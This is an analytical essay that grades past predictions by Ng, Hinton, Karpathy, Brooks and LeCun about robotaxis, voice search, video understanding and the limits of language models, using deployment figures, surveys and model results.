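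Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, is the leading American service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, a record and 50% more than a year before, according to figures from the state regulator (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

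That is plainly a business, but 3,600 cars is about what a large car factory can build in a week. Waymo is moving towards volume production. Instead of buying and converting Jaguars, it now does its own assembly in Arizona, and in August it opened its purpose-built Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Someone who takes "mass-produce" to mean building the cars on a production line at all could say the prediction came true late, but the word usually means building far larger numbers.

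Ng also said that self-driving cars would be "much safer than human-driven cars", without giving a date. Li told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis' safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). That ratio is hard to check without knowing which accidents and drivers he is comparing, and his company runs the taxis. The Californian data are more useful. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 in the second quarter even though the cars drove 18% further. The rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published figures in this form. The figures show that the cars are improving, but not how they compare with human drivers, because they include even the slightest contact and people report few of their own scrapes.

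Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, and began putting them back at the end of July. Its rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then recovered to 357,000 in September.

### How many years early

When self-driving cars were commercialised depends on what counts as "commercialised". On the loosest definition, a company only has to sell rides to the general public in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo did this in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year and a half after Ng's date. Chris Urmson, the roboticist who ran Google's project, had been aiming for 2020, so he was right on this definition.

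But Ng was talking about Baidu, which in August 2022 got permission to charge for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. He had expected this to take three years and it took about six and a half, so he was off by a factor of about two. Hinton, by his own later estimate, was off by a factor of about three.

The strictest definition also requires the cars to drive without remote human help. No large service does this, so by that definition Ng's prediction is more than seven and a half years overdue. That seems too harsh, since he never said the cars would manage without help. He proposed beacons and changes to the roads because he thought they wouldn't. The second definition is the fairest, and the grade of "met late" is based on it.

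Ng's prediction about the roads fared worse than his prediction about the cars. Brooks (2026) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that nobody was planning infrastructure to communicate with cars, though some startups had begun to look at the idea. Companies built cars for existing roads and hired people to assist the cars remotely. Ng was right that the cars would need outside help with unusual situations, but wrong about where it would come from. His remark about hand signals can't be graded because he didn't define "near term" or "reliably".

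By 2018, Ng was asking people on the street to adapt to self-driving cars. He then ran a fund that had invested in the self-driving startup Drive.ai, and an autonomous vehicle had recently hit and killed a pedestrian. "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate,'" he told the Los Angeles Times (2018). In a blog post, Brooks disputed Ng's argument that bystanders should learn to anticipate the cars. Ng's position was a long way from his earlier prediction of "much safer" cars in three years, and it depended on a change in public behavior that no company could bring about by itself.

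### Why the last part took so long

In December 2015, shortly before Ng's forecast, a Baidu car drove itself around a 30-kilometre (18.6-mile) route. This was real progress, but a drive that short provides almost no evidence of how the car handles corner cases. An event that happens once in 10,000 miles had about a 1 in 540 chance of occurring during the drive.

Much longer tests help less than one might think. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, each of which happens once in 10 million miles. (The numbers are invented.) A car will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. After *m* million miles of testing, the share of kinds that the engineers have never seen is

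$$e^{-m/10}$$

After 10 million miles, that figure is 37%. Even if the engineers have fixed every problem they saw, the car will still meet something unfamiliar about every 27,000 miles. Another 10 million miles of testing would increase that distance to only about 74,000 miles.

Real roads are worse than this, because some events are far rarer than others, and a few of the rarest are the most dangerous. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares the problem to working out a lottery's prizes from a sample of tickets. The sample almost certainly won't include the jackpot, the prize that matters most. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, thinks rare events are the main reason driverless cars disappointed, since nobody can list all the odd things that happen on a road.

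Brooks describes an example from his own steep street in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped outside his house, and the driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks believes it hadn't detected the driver and might have injured him, so he walked straight at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more, then turned around, probably because a remote worker had told it to. Brooks thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned around.

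Remote help of this kind let companies remove the driver before the software could handle everything. The worker looks at the camera images and tells the car what to do, such as ignore a traffic light that has lost power, but the car steers itself. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped them. Hubbard calculates that this is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

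Brooks had written in January that such help was "believed to be every few miles". If the regulator's count is complete, help was at least 20 times rarer than that. The count may be incomplete, because it covers only stops, and staff may also advise cars that keep moving. But the rate per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so the bill for remote staff grows with the distance driven. Nearly 48% of the cars' miles in California, up from 41% in the previous quarter, were driven without a passenger and earned nothing.

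Remote help also creates a new way to fail, because many cars can need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. If only a quarter of those crossings had prompted a request, the total would have roughly matched the statewide average of about 1,760 stops a day the following summer. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without remote help.

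Baidu had a worse failure in Wuhan, its largest market, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Its taxis lost contact with the company's servers, and their safety rules made them stop where they were, including on elevated main roads. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports 80 to 100 stopped cars and several rear-end collisions (*萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日*, 2026). One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu records at least 100 stopped cars and, according to the police, no injuries.

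Baidu suspended the service throughout the city. China began to authorise robotaxis again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and in August the cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts. As of early September, Baidu had not publicly explained the fault. A national safety standard that officials finished drafting in June would require cars to handle a lost connection without help from remote staff.

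Developers now hope that software that can reason about a scene will need fewer examples. One developer told Tech Brew (2026) that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, and that a system with some understanding of how people behave needs far fewer. Yann LeCun often says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even if the developers are right, nobody had such software when Ng gave his dates.

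### Brooks's forecasts of 1 January 2018

Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, expected all this to take much longer. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated forecasts, which he has graded every year since. Most have a form like "NET 2028", meaning that he predicts the event will happen no earlier than 2028, not that he expects it that year. A smaller number use "BY" and a year, meaning that he predicts the event will happen by then.

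The list below covers Brooks's main forecasts about driverless taxis in the United States, with his comments from the January 2026 scorecard and from a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Event | No earlier than | Brooks's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Had still not happened in 2023, because people were intervening |
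| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| A service in part of a major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo's "looks and feels like this" eight years early, but has humans in the loop |
| A service on every street of Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village, two dense old neighbourhoods | 2035 | Still open |

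The forecast for 50 cities is the most impressive. Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong, and it has announced no such plan. The deadline has not passed, but the forecast is almost certainly right. The ten-city forecast also holds. Waymo operated in only five cities at the end of 2025 and did not pass ten until 2026, and even then it did not use cars that people also drive.

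The forecasts about a single city are more doubtful. Brooks gave 2032 for any-point service, but by his own account Waymo was offering something that looked like it in San Francisco by the end of 2024. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened early but aren't what people had been promising. He also doesn't concede because Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. His 2021 forecast was also wrong, by less than three months, if a suburb counts as part of a major city, because Waymo's driverless service near Phoenix opened to the public in October 2020.

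"No earlier than" (NET) forecasts are easy to satisfy, because delay can never prove one wrong and technology is usually late. A forecaster who wrote "NET 2100" beside everything would have an almost perfect record. The value of such a forecast depends on how many people expected the event before the date, and in 2018 many did. Brooks reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that he collected in 2017, mostly from company executives, and 18 of them had dates up to 2025. He says that readers thought him very pessimistic. His 2018 forecast that no such service would exist in ten cities before 2025 contradicted most of the industry, and it was correct.

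His definition of "driverless" is harder to defend. Brooks argues that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no human control once it had a destination. Engineers call this level 4 when the car is limited to certain areas and conditions. He points out that three groups of people support Waymo's cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who are paid about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a customer left open. On this view, the companies still promise "driverless" cars but have changed what they mean by the word.

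Brooks has a point about the marketing, and about costs, since a taxi that needs three crews saves less money than one that needs none. But since 2021 SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, has counted advice from a remote person as assistance, not driving, as long as the car steers and brakes itself. A passenger would also call a car with nobody else in it driverless. Brooks refuses to count Tesla too, and there the case is clearer. In October 2025 Musk was promising 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote, every Tesla taxi still had an employee in the front seat or in a car behind it.

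Brooks is also inconsistent. For the 50-city forecast, he has agreed to count cars with remote helpers because "the world has changed out from under me", but that forecast is right on either definition. He keeps the strict definition for the any-point forecast, where the looser one would make him wrong by about eight years. If the looser definition applies throughout, Brooks judged very well how slowly driverless taxis would spread from city to city, but was far too pessimistic about how soon one city would have a good service.

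## Ng, Hinton and Karpathy on speech, images and video, 2012 to 2016

Ng made a five-year forecast about Baidu's search engine eighteen months before he gave dates for the company's cars. The forecast is one of four well-known remarks from these years about machine perception (computers' ability to interpret sound and images), and only two of them had a deadline.

| Remark | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
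|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2014: half of search queries will be speech or images | September 2019 | Missed |
| Hinton, 2014: a system will watch a YouTube video and tell its story | November 2019 | Met late, by about four years |
| Ng, 2016: AI can probably automate any mental task that takes under a second | "Near future" | Cannot be graded |
| Karpathy, 2012: computers are "really, really far away" from understanding a funny photograph | None | Cannot be graded, but too pessimistic |

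### Half of all searches

At a meetup in San Francisco on 17 September 2014, Ng said that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" (VentureBeat, 2014). One in ten Baidu queries already came by speech. Two weeks earlier, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had told a company conference that voice and picture searches would overtake text within five years (Gao, 2014, *Voice searches poised for huge growth, Li says*).

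This is a deployment prediction, and Ng made it conditional. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019) quotes an interview from the same month in which the forecast holds only "if progress continues at its current rate". Baidu had offered voice search for about two years, so speech had gained roughly five percentage points a year. At that rate, speech would reach 35% in 2019, and images would have to supply the other 15%. Ng had reasons to expect faster growth. Many Chinese people were going online for the first time on a phone and had never learned to search by typing, and pointing a camera at a handbag is easier than describing it.

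The analyst Mary Meeker included the forecast in her widely read 2016 report on internet trends, and SISTRIX, a company that makes software for search marketing, traced most later versions to her. By November of that year marketers were crediting it to the research firm comScore and had dropped the part about images. Edit reproduces a tweet with the new wording: "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020". Bizibl's *Just say it* and the polling company YouGov repeat it. KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists it first, in the future tense.

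Enge (2020), in *Why Voice Search May Not Be As Big As You Think*, suggests that comScore got credit for the forecast because it had republished Ng's words. SISTRIX looked for the figure in the comScore study that people usually cite and didn't find it. The retold forecast was harder to meet, because speech alone had to account for half of searches, and in every country rather than at one Chinese company.

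Even the original version is hard to check, because only the search companies can count queries and they seldom publish the results. The best evidence for China comes from CNNIC, the official body that surveys the country's internet users. Its *2019年中国网民搜索引擎使用情况研究报告* (2019) draws on telephone interviews with 1,500 people in June 2019, three months before Ng's deadline. Among those who searched on their phones, 96.6% typed, 40.6% used images and 26.6% used their voice.

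These are shares of people, not of queries, but they limit what the share of queries could have been. Suppose everyone searched equally often and nobody used both speech and images. Then 67% of phone users searched in one of the two new ways at least sometimes, and they would have had to do so for three quarters of their searches for speech and images to make up half of all queries. That is hard to believe when almost all of them also typed. If the two groups overlapped, the required share is higher.

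Another Chinese survey from early 2019, iiMedia Research's *2019Q1中国移动搜索市场研究报告* (2019), found that 41.1% of mobile searchers liked to use voice and 29.5% liked to use images. The two surveys asked different questions, so it is uncertain whether speech or images was more popular. Text led by a wide margin in both, and nearly 80% of mobile searchers in iiMedia's survey liked to use it.

American figures also point to a share well below half. In 2016 Google announced that over 20% of US searches in its Android app were by voice. Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* notes that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, had given a higher figure in 2010, 25% of US Android searches. Enge points out that the 20% leaves out iPhones, searches in a phone's browser, and desktop computers, where hardly anyone searches by voice. According to SISTRIX, the figure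 also includes commands such as setting an alarm. SISTRIX surveyed people in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in 2017 and 2019 and found little growth in the use of voice.

Search Engine Land's *Nine voice search stats to close out 2019* (2019) reports an Adobe survey in which 48% of American consumers used voice for general web searches. The figure counts people rather than searches, including people who speak only one query in a hundred, so it is weaker support for Ng's prediction than it appears.

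The share is still far from half. In May 2026 Google published figures for AI Mode, the version of its search engine that answers in conversation. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S* puts the share of AI Mode queries that aren't text at more than one in six. The company's blog post about the same data, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026), mistakenly gives this as one in six of all US searches, but the data cover only AI Mode. People who choose AI Mode probably use speech and images more than other searchers do.

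For images alone, Google reports more than 25 billion queries a month in Lens, its tool for searching with a camera or picture. It separately reports over five trillion searches a year in total, so Lens accounts for roughly 6%. This is a rough estimate because both figures are minimums and may come from different years.

Poor speech recognition explains only part of the miss. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that Baidu's system sometimes transcribed snippets of Mandarin more accurately than a person. Enge thinks that people tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a person, especially errors no person would make, and that the assistants of 2020 couldn't follow a conversation from one question to the next. Typing is also private and easy to correct. Ng seems to have noticed the problem quickly. A year after the forecast, Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers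 won't take over the world*, quoted him as saying that speech was "largely used by technology enthusiasts" and that talking to a computer as naturally as to a person was "a distant goal".

### Hinton and the YouTube video

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014, Hinton said he expected the most exciting work of the next five years to be on understanding videos and text. He said he would be "disappointed" if in five years there was nothing that could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened" (KDnuggets, *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, 2014).

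Hinton's timing made sense, because at the end of 2014 several laboratories almost simultaneously published systems that could caption photographs. FastML lists Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Hinton's own university, Toronto, among them. A video is a series of photographs, so video may have looked like the next step.

The step from captioning a video to telling a story about it turned out to be large. A story has to connect events, which means keeping track of who is who, noticing what changed between shots, and leaving out nearly everything else. In 2019 researchers were still testing their systems mostly on short clips. MSR-VTT, one of the standard tests, uses clips of 10 to 30 seconds and requires only a single sentence about each. Systems for longer videos typically divided them into events and wrote a sentence for each one, often repeating themselves and confusing characters. The result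 was a list of captions, which isn't much of a story. A generous grader could still accept a good result on a simple cooking video, since Hinton didn't say that the system had to cope with any video at all.

The standard was clearly reached by February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model that could take in about an hour of video at once. In Google's demonstration, the model described the plot of a 44-minute Buster Keaton film. The film is silent, so the model couldn't rely on speech in the soundtrack, which is enough to summarise many YouTube videos. But the film is also famous, and its plot could have been in the model's training data. Google also asked about a piece of paper that someone takes from a character's pocket, and the model found the moment and read the writing on the paper, a detail that a plot summary would be unlikely to include.

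Models that could describe shorter clips in some detail had appeared in 2023, so an exact date depends on how long and how complicated the video has to be. "Met late, by about four years" is a fair grade for the ordinary reading of Hinton's words. How badly he misjudged the matter is less clear. Someone who will be disappointed by a failure presumably thinks success more likely than not, but that covers everything from 55% to 99%. The Brier penalty would be 0.30 at the lower end and 0.98 at the upper. (Generating video is a different problem, on which LeCun has made predictions of his own.)

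### The one-second rule

Ng's best-known rule about AI appeared in a *Harvard Business Review* article (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". He repeated the rule at an event in January 2017, and Fortune (2017) used the word "likely" in reporting it.

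The rule came from supervised learning, the kind of AI that was making money at the time. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right output, such as a transcript for an audio clip. Ng estimated that a speech recognition system needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, and that a program that finds people in photos needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Tasks that take only a quick judgement suit this method because people can label huge numbers of examples cheaply.

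Transcribing speech and naming objects in photographs fit the rule well. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best systems' error rate fell from over 30% in 2010 to about 4% in 2016. Ng's own examples of tasks "ripe for automation" had more mixed results. One was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Driverless taxis now make this judgment many times a day, but their makers needed years longer than Ng had expected, and Brooks's encounter with the Waymo and the delivery driver suggests that the cars can still get it wrong.

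Ng also knew of an exception. A driver understands a construction worker's hand signals in well under a second, but Ng had wanted to replace those signals with beacons. His "probably" allows for such exceptions but gives a reader no way to recognise them.

It is unclear what "automate" means for another of his examples, spotting suspicious behaviour on security video. A hypothetical program that makes one judgement a second and gets 99.9% of them right would make about 29 errors in the 28,800 judgements of an eight-hour shift. That could be an excellent test result but still a nuisance for the guard who has to respond to each alarm. Ng acknowledged part of this difficulty when he wrote that such tasks often belong to a larger business process.

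Ng's one-second rule is hard to grade mainly because "near future" is vague. Boys Who Cried AI's *Andrew Ng*, an anonymously compiled online record of AI predictions, gave the rule a deadline of 2021, which Ng never mentioned, and marked it wrong because automation of one-second tasks was still "narrow and brittle" by then. The rule would look worse with a deadline of 2018 and much better with one of 2026, because general models can now make many quick judgements about pictures and text without being trained specifically for them. A grader would also need a list of one-second tasks drawn up in 2016, because otherwise Ng's supporters can pick tasks that favour him, such as transcription, and his critics can pick ones that don't, such as hand signals.

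Ng called the rule highly imperfect in talks, but it was a useful rough guide in 2016 for managers deciding what to try first. It turned out to be least useful as a guide to what AI would not be able to do. Ng didn't claim that slower tasks were safe from automation, but a reader could easily infer that, and AI systems now write programs and essays that would take a person hours.

### Karpathy and the president's toe

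In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later head of AI at Tesla, wrote a blog post about seeing why a photograph of Barack Obama and several other men was funny, a task that takes most people about a second. According to the caption in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), the president's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010, and Obama jokingly put his toe on the scale.

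In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) tried to list everything a viewer has to know to understand a photograph of the president pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. The viewer has to recognize that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and know that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The man on the scale is looking the other way, so he doesn't know about the foot and will be puzzled by the number. The men behind him can see what is happening and find it funny, especially because the president is doing it. Karpathy himself mistook the setting for a hallway, so even a person can miss part of the scene. The best vision systems of the day could at most name some of the objects. Karpathy wrote that the picture made him "sad about the outlook for AI" and concluded in the title that "we are really, really far away."

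Two years later, Karpathy was among the researchers who advanced this work by publishing working code for captioning photographs. Those early systems could describe some men standing in a room, but they could not infer what one of them believed about his weight.

GPT-4 apparently explained the joke in March 2023, when OpenAI announced the model, which could take images as well as text. Karpathy, who had recently returned to the company, wrote on Twitter that they had tried the photograph and the model solved it. He found this hard to believe, and worried that his post, or something based on it, had been in GPT-4's training data. Paying customers could try the picture themselves that autumn, when OpenAI gave them access to the image feature.

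His worry was justified. The Obama photograph had been on the web for more than a decade. Its public caption reveals the joke, and his post explains it step by step. A model could match the picture to the text it had read and repeat the explanation without working anything out, so the photograph is useless as a test of any model trained on the open web. A better test is a new photograph with the same structure and no published caption, such as one of someone secretly leaning on a suitcase while a friend weighs it. People now ask models to explain pictures they took minutes earlier. The models make mistakes but often get such scenes right, so the broader ability doesn't depend on having memorised the Obama photograph.

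Karpathy gave no date, so his prediction cannot strictly be called wrong. Ten and a half years is a long time in computing, and he was accurate if "really, really far away" meant about a decade. He probably meant longer, because in the same post he suspected that computers would need something like a body and years of experience in the world before they could interpret a scene as people do, and he could barely imagine the learning method that would make this work. GPT-4 had no body and learned instead from an enormous quantity of text and pictures, in which people had already recorded much of what Karpathy thought a machine would have to experience for itself.

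Ng's prediction was therefore too early, because he expected people to change their habits as fast as speech recognition improved. Karpathy's was too late, because he could see how much knowledge a machine needed but not an easy way for it to get that knowledge. Hinton was also about four years too early, though his remark was only about what a system could do. The three cases therefore don't support a general rule that researchers expect too much of the public and too little of the technology.

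## LeCun on what language models cannot do, 2022 to 2026

Karpathy suspected in 2012 that computers would need something like a body before they could make sense of a photograph. Yann LeCun has continued to make a similar argument about large language models as they have improved. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He teaches at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. Many of his claims are about what these models will never do, so they have no deadline.

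| Claim | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | Never | Missed |
| 2024: the longer an LLM's answer, the more likely it is to go wrong, and the risk compounds | None | Cannot be graded, but long agent tasks count against it |
| 2024: systems that plan their answers will have a very different design from LLMs | "Next few years" | Cannot be graded, but wrong so far |
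| 2024: modelling the world by generating video is "doomed to failure" | None | Cannot be graded |
| 2025: nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Not yet due |

### An object on a table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

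LeCun's prediction failed within about fourteen months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered questions like this easily. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but Llama 3, which LeCun's then employer Meta released in April 2024, was trained only on text and can answer them too. The first model to do so may well have been the text-only model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, though nobody seems to have kept a careful record.

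As with Karpathy's photograph, the exact question is no longer a good test, because a transcript of the podcast is on the web. Variations are better tests, because a model that had only memorised the answer should fail if the object is a marble, or if someone jerks the table instead of pushing it steadily. Current models usually get these right too.

LeCun had underestimated what a model can learn from text. When he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman put this to him (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman said that people joke about knocking over cups, and that a model could work out from enough of these jokes that cups fall and break. LeCun replied that people don't need to say what everybody already knows, and that most of what babies learn isn't in any text. He is right that few people write that objects move with tables, but people do write about drinks that spill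 when somebody bumps the table, and a model predicting the next word in thousands of such stories will do better if it has learned the rule.

His stronger reply is that a correct answer does not prove understanding. "We're fooled by their fluency," he told Fridman. Digital Watch's *Language models impress but miss real-world understanding* reports the same view, that LLMs simulate understanding and struggle in unfamiliar situations. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't make his 2022 prediction right. He said then that the information was missing from the models' training data, not that they would answer correctly without understanding. And if no answer could count as evidence of understanding, nobody can check the claim that models lack it.

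LeCun also has a numerical argument for why text is not enough, though his numbers have changed considerably. In March 2024 he said that an LLM's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, had taken in 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes at 20 megabytes a second, or fifty times as much. Ten months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he lowered the visual rate to 2 megabytes a second and raised the training text to nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. The two amounts were now equal, but he still concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

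Counting bytes is a poor way to reach this conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Even at the lower rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in about 7 billion bytes, as much as several thousand long novels. LeCun accepts that text is more compressed than vision, but he argues that the repetition in what we see is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs repetition to find structure.

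### Errors that compound

LeCun's most technical argument concerns how LLMs write. An LLM produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. LeCun's point is that every step carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers. If that risk is *e* for each token, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

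$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, is right about once in 23,000 tries. Better models would still have this problem, because halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer they can produce with the same reliability.

The formula assumes errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption". It also assumes they are permanent, so that one bad token ruins the whole answer.

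The risk of error varies from token to token, because most tokens are easy or have several acceptable alternatives. Suppose only one token in 100 involves a real decision, and the model gets 1% of those decisions wrong. An answer of 1,000 tokens then contains ten decisions and is right about 90% of the time.

Dropping the assumption of permanent errors makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a chance *r*, at each token, of noticing and getting back on track. The probability that it is on track after *n* tokens is

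$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-r-e)^n$$

If *r* is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If *e* is 1% and *r* is 5%, the probability is about 83% after 100 tokens and still about 83% after 1,000. At these lengths, it depends almost entirely on how quickly the model corrects mistakes compared with how often it makes them.

In 2023 there were good reasons to think that language models corrected few of their own mistakes. Authors usually fix their mistakes before publishing, so the text used to train models contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. An early chatbot commenting on a chess game might write that White had lost the queen when it was still on the board, and then continue as if the queen were gone.

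Developers have since trained models by having them attempt long problems and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer, which encourages checking and backtracking. They also let models run programs and read the error messages. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun acknowledges that a system can run and check its output when it is a program or a mathematical proof.

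The long tasks that AI agents completed in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the original formula. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If such a task took an agent 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), a constant 1% risk of failure at each token would make the chance of success effectively zero, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁷. A 46% success rate would require a risk of about one in 130,000 per token. It is much more likely that agents make many mistakes and fix most of them.

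LeCun also told Fridman that LLMs could not plan for situations they had never encountered and could only repeat templates from their training. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, and did original security research along the way. The network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access, but such a break-in still takes a long series of steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

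LeCun's formula does seem to hold in a weaker form, in which the errors that an agent fails to correct compound. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) reanalysed tests of agents by the evaluation group METR and found that success fell roughly exponentially with the time a person would need for the task, as if the agent ran a constant risk of fatal error in every minute of work. But GPT-4 failed half the time on tasks that would take a person a few minutes, and agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun's argument gives no reason to expect the length of tasks that agents can complete to stop growing.

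In the same 2024 interview, LeCun also objected that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token and so cannot think harder about a harder question. He expected many systems "over the next few years" to plan their answers before giving them, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. The first half of this prediction came true six months later, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long workings before it answers. But o1 still wrote those workings one token at a time, as autoregressive LLMs do. The long workings got around his objection because, as LeCun had said himself, total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model that writes more before answering does more computing.

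### Sora and the prediction of video

LeCun appeared at the World Governments Summit's *Will AI Lead Us to Our End?* (2024) session in Dubai on 13 February 2024. Two days later OpenAI showed Sora, which makes videos of up to a minute from written descriptions. Fortune (2024) quoted a technology reviewer with 18 million YouTube followers who called one of the videos among the most convincing AI videos he had ever seen. LeCun's better-documented statements from before and after Sora complicate the common claim that the timing proves how quickly events refuted him.

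In 2022 LeCun said that a model can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so words in a dictionary but can't list every possible next frame of a video. "We just have no idea how to do this properly," he said. Three weeks after OpenAI announced Sora, he told Lex Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had been trying to predict video for about ten years and that the result was "a complete failure".

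LeCun was talking about systems that learn how the world works by predicting video, not about whether computers could make pictures. He hoped that this learning would help the systems recognise objects or plan actions. His slides for a Harvard talk in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024) list images and video among the things that self-supervised learning, his favourite method, can generate. But he also wrote in them that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities", so it is easy to see why people thought he had ruled out Sora.

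Sora uses a method called diffusion, which produces one plausible video without needing to list the possible frames. Engineers add random noise to real videos and train a network to remove a little of it. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes some at each step until a clear video is left.

OpenAI described its work on Sora as a path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world". LeCun objected, writing that modelling the world for action by generating pixels was "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* reports that he distinguished producing a video from understanding how the world works.

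Generating a plausible video is different from predicting what will happen. A generated video of a cup falling off a table can look plausible whether the cup bounces or shatters, but a robot carrying a particular cup needs to predict what will happen to that cup if it lets go. Sora's early videos also contained mistakes that no working model of the physical world should make. In one, two pirate ships fight inside a cup of coffee. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article in Ng's newsletter The Batch, points out that the cup's rim leaves the frame as the camera moves and then rises out of the waves.

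LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. His group released V-JEPA, the version for video, at almost the same time as Sora. Training hides part of a video, typically the same region in 16 consecutive frames. A network called an encoder turns both the full video and the partly hidden one into lists of numbers, called representations. A second network is trained to predict the full video's representation from that of the partly hidden one. It never has to fill in the pixels, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a windy tree will move. But the encoder could also give every video the same representation, which would make prediction easy and useless. Much of the research goes into preventing this.

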